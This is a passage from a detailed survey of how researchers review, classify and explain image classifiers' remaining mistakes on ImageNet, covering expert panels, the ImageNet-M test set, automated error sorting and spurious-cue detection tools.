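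### Newer models

Since 2020, models have become much more accurate on distorted images, but their mistakes have not become human-like to the same degree. Li and colleagues tested 19 people and 58 models on ImageNet pictures with six artificial distortions, such as stickers and mosaics. The best models matched or beat the best person, but the κ between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models.

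Some of the difference comes from how the experiments present the images. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the images before giving them to an OpenCLIP model. The model's agreement with people (κ) rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the gap to people's agreement with each other. The people had seen the sharp images for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision picks up little fine detail in that time. Some of the images that only people missed were therefore probably clear enough for people to classify with a longer look.

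Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. People agreed with each other about which images were hard, and no model came close to that level of agreement. But when the distortion was so strong that people were only guessing, they agreed far less. This helps identify images that don't contain enough information to determine the answer, because people who can't tell what an image shows make unrelated guesses. The study also measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong class, which κ does not measure. On mildly distorted images, several models came close to people on this measure.

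The most human-like result so far is for silhouettes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes and compared them with ten people from an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were also as consistent with people as people were with each other, while the other 30 had a median of 78% of that level. With only 80 images, the order of the models is uncertain, and silhouettes lack the colour, texture and background that models can use in photographs. Still, the result suggests that a model can be more accurate than people while making similar mistakes.

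### Ignorance, shared mistakes and faulty keys

Wrong labels can make unrelated observers seem alike. Suppose a person and a model each recognise 80% of objects and their mistakes are unrelated, so κ should be 0. Then suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and neither observer ever gives a wrong label as an answer. Both are marked wrong on all of these images, and κ rises to 0.29. That is close to the κ between two people on the images with conflicting shapes and textures. Merging ImageNet's classes into 16 groups avoids much of this problem, since a ferret labelled "polecat" would still be in the right group. On the full 1,000 classes, researchers would need to correct the labels before calculating κ.

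Models can also fail on the same image for reasons unrelated to it. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 close-up photographs of skin that every model in the study misclassified. If each image had been equally likely to cause an error, there would have been between 0 and 3 such photographs. The possible causes listed in the paper include features of the images, biases from training, and similarities in the models' data and design. A failure shared by all models is therefore a reason to check the image, but it doesn't prove that the image is ambiguous.

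People can share a mistake too, as when the crowd workers accepted "scorpion" for the camel spider. Counting votes can't reveal a shared mistake, and neither can giving people longer to look, because someone who has never heard of a camel spider won't be able to name one even after ten seconds.

Researchers can separate ignorance from ambiguity by showing the same images to experts. The expert who relabelled the weasel photographs recognised many of the "polecats" as domestic ferrets. Crowd workers might well have disagreed about these, even though the images were clear enough to identify the animals. Some of the "minks" were too unclear even for the expert. If a model's prediction for one of those differs from the label, it may be impossible to show that the prediction is wrong.

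## Reviewing every remaining mistake by hand

Votes and viewing times can show that an image is probably clear, but not why a model got it wrong. To find that out, someone has to look at the image, its labels and the model's answer together. In *Why Do Deep Neural Networks Still Not Recognize These Images?*, Lee, Agarwal and Kim (2017) did this for 400 mistakes, picked at random from a classifier's failures on the validation set. The classifier combined five networks and had an error rate of 3.29%, presumably under the competition's five-answer rule. One observer went through all 400 mistakes to come up with categories, then went through them again to sort them.

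| Category | Images | Example or typical case |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is wrong | 130 (32.5%) | Odd lighting or motion blur |
| The labelled object is there but doesn't stand out | 87 (21.8%) | The model names a more prominent object |
| The original label is wrong | 79 (19.8%) | A flute labelled "oboe" |
| The label and the prediction mean nearly the same | 61 (15.2%) | "Monitor" and "desktop computer" |
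| The image is hard even for people | 43 (10.8%) | A bandage that looks like bacon |

Lee and colleagues counted the 173 images in the first and last groups as failures of the model and considered its answer acceptable for the other 227, or 57%. Most of the animal pictures had wrong labels, so they concluded that networks are far better than people at classifying animals. The evidence for this is thin, because a single observer judged the labels, and someone who can't tell two species apart can't reliably say which label is correct.

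### How the panel worked

Five years later, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake of a much stronger model, ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters. It had trained on JFT-3B, a private Google collection of about three billion images, and then on ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy was 89.5%, and its multi-label accuracy was 96.3% on Shankar and colleagues' labels for 20,000 validation images, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

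The panel had five members, apparently the paper's five authors. One of them, Rebecca Roelofs, had also worked on the labels they started from. They didn't use crowd workers because many of the remaining mistakes are too hard for non-experts to judge.

For each mistake, the reviewers saw the image, the model's answer and confidence, the labels already accepted for the image, and the classes that earlier reviewers had rejected. They could look up similar classes in Shankar and colleagues' labelling guide and browse all the validation images of a class. When a class's images didn't fit its dictionary definition, the reviewers relied on the images. They also merged a few classes that overlap almost completely, such as "missile" and "projectile missile".

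The review had five steps:

1. **Find the new answers.** For 221 of the 676 images, ViT-3B gave an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged it yet.
2. **Vote separately.** All five reviewers judged each new answer as correct, unclear or wrong, or decided that the original label was faulty.
3. **Discuss disagreements.** If the vote was not unanimous, the group looked at the image together, and those in the minority argued their case.
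4. **Take a final vote.** The majority decided, and a tie counted as "unclear". This step removed 140 images and left 536.
5. **Check everything again.** The panel re-examined all 536 images, including those that earlier reviewers had judged. They could still overturn a verdict, and they gave each remaining mistake a type and a severity.

The discussion changed some results, because one reviewer sometimes noticed evidence that the other four missed. In one image, the classifier had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and searched for pictures of that city's taxis. They found the same car model with the same style of licence plate, so they accepted the answer.

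### How many mistakes were genuine

The panel removed 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes, or 44%, and confirmed the other 378. ViT-3B's measured error rate depends heavily on the labels used. It is 10.5% under top-1 scoring, 3.7% with the earlier multi-label set, and 2.1% with the panel's labels.

The model's answer was not necessarily correct in all 298 cases. The total also includes unclear answers and images with faulty labels:

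- An image labelled "tape player" also fits the model's answer, "cassette", so the panel added it as a correct label.
- An image labelled "bee" shows a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. The model answered "fly", and the panel marked the original label as faulty.
- The study's title, *When does dough become a bagel?*, comes from an image labelled "dough" that the model called a bagel. The dough was in the shape of a bagel but not yet baked, and the researchers thought it unreasonable to penalise the model for this.

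Of the 298 images that dropped out, the vote on new answers (step 4) removed 140, so the last step (step 5) must have removed 158. Only 81 of the images left for step 5 had new answers, so the panel must have reversed at least 77 (17%) of the 455 rejections already made by Shankar and colleagues' reviewers. Those reviewers had judged the answers before they wrote their guide. A team that repeats this procedure should re-examine old rejections as well as new answers.

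Lee and colleagues excused 57% of mistakes, compared with 44% for Vasudevan and colleagues. But Lee's group started from the original labels, while Vasudevan's started from labels that already accepted several objects per image, so the lower figure doesn't mean that models had become worse at giving defensible answers.

### The four types of mistake

The reviewers came up with the types after looking at many of the mistakes. The exact counts in the table come from *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, which later used the panel's verdicts to test a program that sorts mistakes.

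| Type | Correct label | Model's answer | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Wall clock | Sundial | 242 | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, out-of-vocabulary | Syringe | Hamster | 54 | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | Mouse, desk, monitor, screen | Desktop computer | 52 | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical | Stove | Hamper | 30 | 7.9% |

In a **fine-grained error**, the model confuses two similar classes, one of which is a correct label. Many involve animals, such as two breeds of dog, but some happen because a class is vague. "Bake shop", for example, covers both bakeries and baked goods.

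In an **out-of-vocabulary error**, the image contains an object that has no ImageNet class, and the model predicts a similar class instead. For example, one image labelled "syringe" also shows a chinchilla. ImageNet has no chinchilla class, and the model predicted "hamster". That was roughly the right kind of animal, but the only correct label was "syringe".

A mistake counts as a **spurious correlation** if the predicted object isn't in the image but the surroundings suggest it. In the example, the model predicts a desktop computer where there is only a desk with a monitor and a mouse. The panel also used this type when the model seemed to be naming an object in the image but chose a class that doesn't resemble the correct one in appearance or meaning. The type therefore partly collects mistakes that don't fit the other types.

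A **non-prototypical** mistake happens when an object has a form that is unusual for its class and resembles another class. For example, one stove looked enough like a hamper that the model mistook it for one.

Vasudevan and colleagues compared the mistake types with WordNet's hierarchy. The panel had called 80.9% of the mistakes fine-grained where the correct and predicted classes share a parent, and 54.3% where the classes are three levels apart. The types broadly match this independent measure of similarity, but the hierarchy could not have replaced the reviewers. For example, "goblet" and "vase" are four levels apart in WordNet, but the panel reasonably called confusing them a fine-grained mistake.

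The mistakes were also spread over many classes. All but a handful of the pairs of confused classes came up only once or twice, so cleaning the training data for a few troublesome classes would fix only a small part of the remaining error.

### Major and minor mistakes

The panel also rated each mistake as major or minor. A mistake is major if a person who understands the class definitions would find it obviously wrong. It is minor if that person would probably call it wrong, but for a subtler reason. Calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle is a major mistake, even though the pieces have roughly the right shape. Confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, two breeds of large white dog, is a minor one.

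Of the 378 genuine mistakes, 40.7% were major and 59.3% minor, so ViT-3B made an obvious mistake on fewer than 1 in 100 images. Severity depends on the model's answer as well as the image, so another model could make a minor mistake on an image where ViT-3B made a major one.

Minor mistakes are poor evidence about robustness, since some are so subtle that even trained people might disagree about them. Major mistakes are more informative, but the recommended scoring leaves out drawings and heavily edited pictures, which a robust model should still recognise.

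### A second model and a second test set

The panel also reviewed the mistakes of Greedy Soups, a model made by averaging the weights of several trained networks, to see whether other models make similar mistakes. Its top-1 accuracy was 90.9%. It made 341 apparent mistakes when scored against the labels corrected after the first review, and the panel hadn't seen 198 of these answers before. The panel accepted 82 answers as correct and found faulty labels in another 10 cases, which left 249 genuine mistakes and a multi-label accuracy of 98.6%.

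The panel also examined 100 of the more than 900 unreviewed ViT-3B errors on the newer test set, ImageNetV2. They removed 47 and sorted the other 53.

| | ViT-3B, ImageNet | Greedy Soups, ImageNet | ViT-3B, ImageNetV2 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine mistakes | 378 | 249 | 53 |
| Fine-grained | 64.0% | 69.1% | 66.0% |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 14.3% | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 12.9% | 15.1% |
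| Non-prototypical | 7.9% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| Major | 40.7% | 35.7% | 41.5% |

Vasudevan and colleagues compared the shares with chi-square tests, which check whether sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. They found no significant differences, but the shares could still differ, because a test on a small sample can miss a real difference.

With only 53 mistakes from ImageNetV2, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 55% for the share of major mistakes and about 4% to 20% for the share of out-of-vocabulary errors. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the share of major mistakes only if the true difference were at least about 20 percentage points. The sample still shows that many apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 aren't genuine, since the lower end of the interval for that share is about 38%.

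The comparison with Greedy Soups is more precise, but it could still reliably detect only a true difference of about 11 points or more. If the stronger model's share of major mistakes really is 5 points lower, as in the table, a test of this size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Vasudevan and colleagues found no statistical evidence that major mistakes disappear first as models improve, but the samples are so small that this remains quite possible.

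Greedy Soups is also not a fully independent check. About 140 of its 249 mistakes are the same wrong answers that ViT-3B gave to the same images, so they have the same type and severity. The differences between the two models are more informative. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but made new apparent mistakes on 170 images that ViT-3B had got right, which a review of ViT-3B alone would have missed.

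### Comparison with the best human labeller

Shankar and colleagues had tested five people on 1,000 of the validation images. Vasudevan and colleagues took the most accurate of the five and rescored this person's answers with the new labels:

| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
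| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Both models beat the labeller overall because they were better at recognising organisms. The labeller was still slightly better on objects, where knowledge of species doesn't matter.

On 1,000 images, ViT-3B leads the labeller by about 4 images overall and Greedy Soups leads by about 12. On objects, the labeller leads Greedy Soups by only about one image. The comparison may also favour the models, because the panel re-examined their rejected answers but not the labeller's. Before the new labels, the labeller had scored 97.3%, or about 27 mistakes. If a second look had reversed 17% of these, as it did for the earlier rejections of ViT-3B's answers, the labeller would have gained 4 or 5 images and caught up with ViT-3B. The true rate would probably be lower, since Shankar and colleagues' reviewers already knew the classes better by the time they judged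 the human answers. This difference in reviewing is less likely to explain the lead of Greedy Soups, but one person's score is weak evidence about human ability in general.

### Looking for causes in the training images

Vasudevan and colleagues also looked for explanations in the training set. For each validation image, they found the 10 most similar training images using ViT-3B's internal representation from before it was trained on ImageNet.

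This search found the 797 validation images that also appear in the training set. Vasudevan and colleagues were the first to notice that the two labels never match. Removing these images hardly changed ViT-3B's performance. The researchers also found near-duplicates, which they consider a more serious problem because they are hard to count.

Similar training images sometimes explained why a model had learned a spurious correlation. For example, if most training pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor and a keyboard, a model may learn to predict "desktop computer" whenever both appear.

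### ImageNet-M, a test made of major mistakes

The review also produced a small test set, ImageNet-M (for "major"). Vasudevan and colleagues wanted images on which a good model should be able to score 100%, so they started with ViT-3B's roughly 155 major mistakes. They then ran three other models with different training: Greedy Soups, CoCa (an image-text model that had not trained on ImageNet's labels), and a model that had first trained on Instagram photos. They kept an image if at least three of the four models made a major mistake on it.

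This left 68 images: 36 with fine-grained errors, 15 with spurious correlations, 12 with out-of-vocabulary errors and 5 with non-prototypical objects. The researchers checked every model's answer to these images and tried to add all the correct labels that no model had proposed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that images many models get wrong are often mislabelled, so a set like this needs to be checked by hand.

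| Model | Helped to select the images | Correct out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | Yes | 0 |
| Instagram model | Yes | 9 |
| Greedy Soups | Yes | 19 |
| CoCa without ImageNet training | Yes | 24 |
| Most older models, from AlexNet to the ResNets | No | 10 to 25 |
| CoCa after ImageNet training | No | 42 |

The first four scores mostly reflect how the researchers chose the images. ViT-3B had to be wrong on all of them, and at most one of the other three could be right on each. The four scores add up to 52, so one model was right on 52 images and all four were wrong on the other 16. CoCa did best of the four even though it had the lowest multi-label accuracy on the full set, 94.2%. Its training differed most from ViT-3B's, so it probably shared fewer of ViT-3B's mistakes.

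Many older models scored about as well as Greedy Soups, although they are much less accurate on ImageNet as a whole. The images are therefore ones that a few strong models of 2022 happened to get wrong, and are not equally hard for every model. The model that scored 42 did much better, but it may have had an advantage, because the selection rule kept 24 images that the other version of CoCa got right.

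A score on 68 images is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 42 correct answers runs from about 50% to 72%. Vasudevan and colleagues advise against using ImageNet-M only to rank models. In their hypothetical example, model A gets 40 images right and makes only minor mistakes on the rest, while model B gets 55 right but makes only major mistakes. Model A could be the better choice for some uses despite its lower score.

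Someone who tests a new model on ImageNet-M should check by hand whether each answer marked wrong really is wrong, and then judge the type and severity of each mistake. When the researchers tested four newer models, they found five answers that nobody had reviewed, and one of these was correct. TensorFlow now distributes the 68 ImageNet-M images as a separate part of the relabelled dataset.

### Weak points of the review

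The types of mistake overlap. Labelling a wall clock that looks like a sundial as a sundial could count as a fine-grained mistake, because both are timepieces, or as a non-prototypical one, because the clock is unusual. Reviewers can also disagree about whether something is a mistake at all. Lee and colleagues' observer treated "monitor" and "desktop computer" as nearly the same, and might have accepted the answer that the panel called a spurious correlation.

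*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* examines 85 of ViT-3B's mistakes that its program and the panel had assigned to different types. The researchers considered the panel's choice clearly better for only 32. They may have been too generous to their own program, but many of these mistakes probably do fit more than one type.

The uncertainty affects the rare types most. If 20 of the 242 fine-grained errors were really non-prototypical, the fine-grained share would fall only from 64% to 59%, but the non-prototypical share would rise from 8% to 13%. A second panel could measure how stable the classifications are by sorting the same mistakes without seeing the first panel's choices.

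The name "spurious correlation" also suggests a cause that the reviewers could not observe. They could see a monitor and a mouse in the image, but not whether these led the model to predict "desktop computer". Researchers could test this by covering the monitor and mouse and checking whether the prediction changes.

**The reviewers knew the model's answer.** Someone asked whether a yellow car could be a taxi will look for signs that it is one. The panel worked hard to confirm the model's answer, and might not have done the same for a class no model had suggested. Discussion could correct one reviewer's oversight, but not a bias all five shared from seeing the same suggestion. Mixing plausible wrong answers in with the model's would have shown how lenient the reviewers were.

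**The panel reviewed only apparent mistakes.** As Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out images on which the model repeated a wrong label.

The scores that Volkov and colleagues published for EVA-02 can be used to estimate how many such images there could be. Excluding images with no ImageNet class, EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,940 images. But it answered correctly on only about 42,570 of the images whose original label is correct, so it must have repeated a wrong label on at least 1,370 images. At the same rate, a set of 20,000 images would contain about 570 repeated wrong labels.

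The number for ViT-3B could be quite different. Shankar and colleagues had already found some of the wrong labels, and the recommended scoring leaves those images out. Some of ReImageNet's corrections may also be wrong. But Shankar and colleagues rejected far fewer original labels than ReImageNet's annotators did, so ViT-3B could still have made hundreds of hidden mistakes, perhaps as many as the 378 that the panel confirmed.

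Reviewers could estimate how many of the answers counted as correct are really mistakes by checking a random sample. If they checked 500 of 18,000 such answers and found 10 mistakes, the estimate for the whole set would be 360, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 200 to 650.

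## Sorting mistakes automatically across many models

A panel of five needed several rounds to review ViT-3B's 676 apparent mistakes. If 962 models each made that many, there would be about 650,000 to judge. At 67 seconds each, the pace of Northcutt and colleagues' careful reviewers, this would take one person about six years. Reviewers could reuse some verdicts, since models often give the same wrong answer to the same image, but most models make more mistakes than ViT-3B. The reviewers' standards might also drift over the years, which would distort comparisons between models.

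In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Momchil Peychev and three colleagues at ETH Zurich describe a program they wrote to sort mistakes into the panel's four types. Collecting answers from 962 models took six days on one graphics card, and sorting the mistakes took about 12 hours.

### One image, step by step

The program tests each wrong answer against a fixed series of explanations and stops at the first that fits. For example, one image originally labelled "coral reef" shows two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, a species with no ImageNet class, and a model predicts "rock beauty", an angelfish that does have a class.

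1. **Overlapping classes.** The program accepts an answer that means the same as the original label or something broader. It accepts "tusker" for an African elephant, but not "African elephant" for a tusker, which might be a boar. "Rock beauty" is not a broader term for a coral reef, so the image goes on to the next step.
2. **Missing labels.** The program accepts any class in Shankar and colleagues' labels, as corrected by the panel. "Rock beauty" isn't among them for this image, so the answer counts as a mistake.
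3. **Fine-grained errors.** The researchers went through all 1,000 classes and put together those that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. This gave 161 groups of 2 to 31 classes, with 74 classes left over. A mistake is fine-grained if the answer and a correct label share a group. "Rock beauty" is in a group of fish and "coral reef" is not.
4. **Out-of-vocabulary errors.** The program uses CLIP to find the ten most similar training images. At least one must have a label from the same group as the model's answer. Here all ten are labelled "rock beauty", so the image probably shows a similar fish. The program then collects possible names from the answer's group and from nearby entries in WordNet, and CLIP picks the best match. If that name is not an ImageNet class, the mistake is out-of-vocabulary. The best match here is a butterflyfish, so the program stops.
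5. **Non-prototypical examples.** The researchers found no good rule for detecting unusual objects, so the program checks whether the image is one of the 36 that the panel had marked as non-prototypical.
6. **Spurious correlations.** The program has a list of 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in at least two images in Beyer and colleagues' labels. The list leaves out pairs from the same group, and the researchers didn't use the test images to make it. A mistake is a spurious correlation if the answer and a correct label form one of these pairs. For example, a model predicted "ski" for an image of a ski mask and an alp.
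7. **Unexplained failures.** The researchers consider whatever is left to be especially severe. Peychev and colleagues give the example of a basket that a model called a pillow.

If step 4 had missed the butterflyfish, the reef image would have gone on to step 5, where it would count as non-prototypical if it was on the panel's list. Otherwise, the mistake would be a spurious correlation if "coral reef" and "rock beauty" are a listed pair, and a severe failure if they are not. They may well be listed, since photographs of reef fish often show the reef.

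Step 4 is the most complicated and has some weak points. No ImageNet class is an ancestor of another in WordNet, so every ancestor of the model's answer counts as out-of-vocabulary. If CLIP picks a general word like "bicycle" over the specific class "bicycle-built-for-two", the program will treat the object as having no class, even if it is a tandem missing from the labels. In one image labelled "barrow", a model predicted "shopping basket" and CLIP picked "shopping cart". Because "shopping cart" is an ImageNet class, the program ruled out an out-of-vocabulary error, but CLIP's choice could also mean that "shopping cart" was missing from the labels.

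People find this step difficult too. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators check 2,597 images that ReImageNet had left without a class, mostly because its annotators were unsure. They found that 37% did show an ImageNet class.

### Agreement with the panel

The panel had already sorted ViT-3B's 378 genuine mistakes, so Peychev and colleagues could compare their program's results with the panel's. Each column of the table takes the mistakes that the panel assigned to one type and shows how the program sorted them.

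| Program's type | Panel: fine-grained | Panel: out-of-vocabulary | Panel: non-prototypical | Panel: spurious correlation | Program's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 192 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 224 |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 15 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 49 |
| Non-prototypical | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 10 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 31 |
| Unexplained | 25 | 14 | 0 | 23 | 62 |
| Panel's total | 242 | 54 | 30 | 52 | 378 |

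The researchers report that the program agreed with the panel on 73.1% of mistakes, but this figure excludes the 62 mistakes it could not explain. With those included, it agreed on 231 of 378, or 61%. A program that called every mistake fine-grained would have agreed on 64%.

The program's agreement with the panel varies widely by type of mistake. The program found 192 of the panel's 242 fine-grained errors, but only 20 of the 54 out-of-vocabulary errors and 7 of the 52 spurious correlations. The 12 matches for non-prototypical images are not independent evidence, because the program looks these up in the panel's own list. The results are similar for Greedy Soups, the other model the panel reviewed, with agreement on 163 of 249 mistakes.

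The panel may sometimes have been wrong too. For Greedy Soups, as for ViT-3B, the researchers clearly preferred the panel's type of mistake in fewer than half of the disagreements (26 of 57), not counting the unexplained mistakes.

The researchers call these unexplained mistakes severe, but the panel had classified 39 of ViT-3B's 62 as fine-grained or out-of-vocabulary, meaning it thought the model had named something similar to an object in the image. "Unexplained" is therefore more accurate than "severe", at least for strong models.

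### What a different order would give

The steps run from the least to the most severe type of mistake, so a mistake that fits several types gets the mildest one. The researchers count fine-grained and out-of-vocabulary errors as minor and treat non-prototypical examples and spurious correlations as more serious but explainable.

The table shows what would happen if the program looked up non-prototypical images first. All 30 mistakes that the panel put in this type would then stay there:

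| Program's type | Published order | Non-prototypical first |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 224 | 211 or fewer |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 49 | 47 or fewer |
| Non-prototypical | 12 | 30 or more |
| Spurious correlation | 31 | 28 or fewer |
| Unexplained | 62 | 62 |

The figures are limits because the panel may have marked some of these images as non-prototypical only when it reviewed Greedy Soups. A mistake is unexplained only if it fits none of the types, so the number of unexplained mistakes is the same whatever order the types are checked in. This makes it a safer basis for comparing models than the share of any one type. The number still depends on how broad the groups are. If the researchers had put all 120 dog breeds in one group, every confusion between two breeds would count as minor.

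The program classified three of the panel's non-prototypical mistakes as spurious correlations, although it should have caught them one step earlier if it followed the published order. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so anyone who reuses the program should check the order in the code.

### Trends across 962 models

The models range from AlexNet to large vision transformers, and their training sets range from about a million images to billions. For some models, missing labels explain up to 60% of top-1 errors. The number of these errors rises with accuracy, as models recognise more of the objects in an image, and then falls. Peychev and colleagues attribute the fall to strong models having learned which object ImageNet tends to label when an image contains several.

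More accurate models have a smaller share of unexplained mistakes among those that remain after the first two steps. For the best models, the program explains up to 85% of these remaining mistakes and 95% of all top-1 errors. At that rate, a model with 90% top-1 accuracy would make an unexplained mistake on about 1 image in 200. The researchers conclude that accuracy understates progress, because the worst mistakes disappear fastest.

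This doesn't show whether the mistakes the panel called major also disappear first, because the panel judged how obvious each mistake was, while the program assigns severity only by type. More than half of the images in ImageNet-M, the panel's set of major mistakes, involve fine-grained errors, which the program always counts as minor.

The pattern differs between organisms and artefacts, which are objects made by people:

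| | Organisms (410 classes) | Artefacts (522 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained errors | Up to 88% of mistakes | Up to 50% |
| Out-of-vocabulary errors | Less common | More common, and their share rises faster with accuracy |
| Spurious correlations | Roughly constant share | Share rises with accuracy, to as much as 15% |
| Unexplained failures | Smaller share, falling steadily | Larger share, falling about three times as fast above 93% multi-label accuracy |

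The researchers suggest that ImageNet's classes cover the organisms in its images more completely, while pictures of artefacts are often cluttered with objects that have no class. This is plausible, but gaps in the labels could produce some of the same pattern, because nobody had reviewed all the answers of these 962 models. If an image labelled "desk" also shows a lamp that nobody recorded, a model that answers "table lamp" is correct, but the program counts the answer as a mistake. If desks and table lamps are a listed pair, the program classifies the mistake as a spurious correlation. This probably happens most with cluttered pictures of artefacts and with strong models that detect small objects, where the share of spurious correlations rises.

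To help test this, researchers could rerun the first two steps with ReImageNet, from Volkov and colleagues, and see how many of these mistakes remain. ReImageNet records more objects and covers all 50,000 validation images instead of 20,000.

Models trained on larger datasets also had slightly fewer unexplained failures than other models with the same accuracy. More of their mistakes were fine-grained. The researchers think that more data helps a model recognise the general kind of object in a difficult image, even if it gets the exact class wrong. They compared existing models, which differ in more than their data, so they can't show that the data caused the difference. Model size made little difference among models with the same accuracy.

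The 962 models also provide fewer than 962 independent results, because many are versions of the same network with different image sizes or training data, and all were tested on the same images. The general trends are clear enough, but the confidence intervals around the fitted lines are probably too narrow.

Applying the program to another dataset takes more manual work, because someone has to group the classes, collect complete labels and mark the unusual images. For ImageNet-A, a set of difficult images from 200 of the same classes, the researchers could reuse the groups but had to skip the non-prototypical step. The program explained at most about half of the mistakes on ImageNet-A.

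### Whether the model used the cue

The spurious-correlation step shows only that two classes often appear together, not that one led the model to predict the other. A model might label a ski mask as a ski because it relies on snow, the word "ski" in its training captions, or some shape in the picture. The step also misses any cue that isn't an ImageNet class, such as a green pasture.

A better test is to add the suspected cue to an image and see whether the answer changes. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, looked for such cues in what a model had learned. They added a simple classification layer to CLIP, starting each class's weights at CLIP's representation of the class name, and trained the layer on ImageNet. They then compared the trained weights with concepts from image captions that had nothing to do with any class. If w_k is the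 weight vector for class k and e_c represents concept c,

score(k, c) = w_k · e_c − minⱼ (wⱼ · e_c)

A high score means the concept is much closer to class k than to the class it fits least. For example, "firemen" scored highly for "fire truck".

To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet classified every picture without firemen as a peafowl, but only 5.3% of those with firemen. It classified 93.4% of the pictures with firemen as "fire truck", although none contained one. This is strong evidence that the model used the firemen as a cue. Peychev and colleagues' program could not have found the link, because ImageNet has no class for firefighters.

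ResNet-50's accuracy also fell from 100% to 30.1% on the pictures with firemen. But the published comparison gives only its accuracy, and it could have failed partly because the bird was smaller or partly hidden. The researchers report detailed results for only three such cues, so the experiment doesn't show how often cues like this cause mistakes on ordinary photographs.

Another test is to show a model images that contain the cue but not the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) used this test to confirm harmful cues in ImageNet, and found that the cue alone was enough to make a model predict the class.

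### Newer tools

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 automatically test which cues a model relies on. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues had a language model guess which features a vision model relies on, then generate and edit images to test the guess. If the results didn't fit, it made another guess. To check the tool's answers, they tested it on 130 models they had built to depend on known cues. The tool also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities, so it is useful for models whose data and inner workings are secret. It found a classifier that relied on background vegetation to recognise daisies.

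These tools show what a model relies on to recognize a class, but they don't measure how many of its mistakes a cue explains. They could therefore help check the program's spurious correlations, but they couldn't replace the sorting.

Other tools look for groups of images on which a model does badly. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a language model to describe each image by features such as colour, pose and background, then searches for combinations with low accuracy. On five ImageNet classes of bears, including teddy bears, it found 1,086 such groups for ResNet-18. One was white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which ResNet-18 confused with polar bears.

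Many of the groups overlap, and some are probably due to chance. A group counted if it had at least 10 images and its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below average. If a model is right 78% of the time, about 1 in 20 random groups of 10 images would meet that standard. Testing the groups on a second set of images would show which ones are real.

Chen and colleagues also compared the worst tenth of the groups for ResNet-18, CLIP and another image-text model. These sets overlapped by only 31% on average, so models can have a similar mix of error types but fail on different kinds of images.

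Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, worked in the opposite order. They first grouped similar images, then had a language model describe each group. They subtracted the average representation of a class from each image's representation so that the groups would reflect the surroundings more than the object. This worked for artificial disturbances they had added to photographs of dogs. For military vehicles, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the method was not ready to replace human inspection.

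A description of a group of mistakes can also be misleading about their cause. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) used models that first predict features people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then use these to predict the class. The researchers could therefore change one feature and see how the predicted class changed. In a dataset where land birds usually appear on land, one group of mistakes consisted of land birds on water. The background alone doesn't explain these mistakes, because the model got about 80% of such images right. In this group, the model had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, a feature it associated with water birds. The method needs labels for all these features, and the researchers did not test it on ImageNet.

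Multimodal language models may need different categories. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious correlations from such models, had GPT-4.5 sort them and checked the results by hand. Objects that often appear together were only one of the types. Others included misleading backgrounds, materials and textures, and objects that look alike. The ImageNet panel would probably have called mistakes of this last type fine-grained or non-prototypical.

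These models can also repeat their mistakes. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) found that the 100 most common confusions in one set of images accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes on new images in fine-grained classification. By contrast, the panel had found that almost every pair of classes ViT-3B confused came up only once or twice. But ViT-3B made only 378 genuine mistakes across 1,000 classes, so pairs had little chance to recur. Where confusions repeat, reviewers could cover many mistakes quickly by judging the most common pairs first.

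Automatic sorting still needs complete labels. *RBT4DNN* (2025) tested three ImageNet classifiers on generated images and found 932 failures, about a third of which all three models shared. "Daisy" was one of the two most common wrong answers among the shared failures, because some of the images showed a moth on a daisy. Multi-label accuracy would have counted "daisy" as correct for those images.

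## Annotating what makes each image unusual in ImageNet-X

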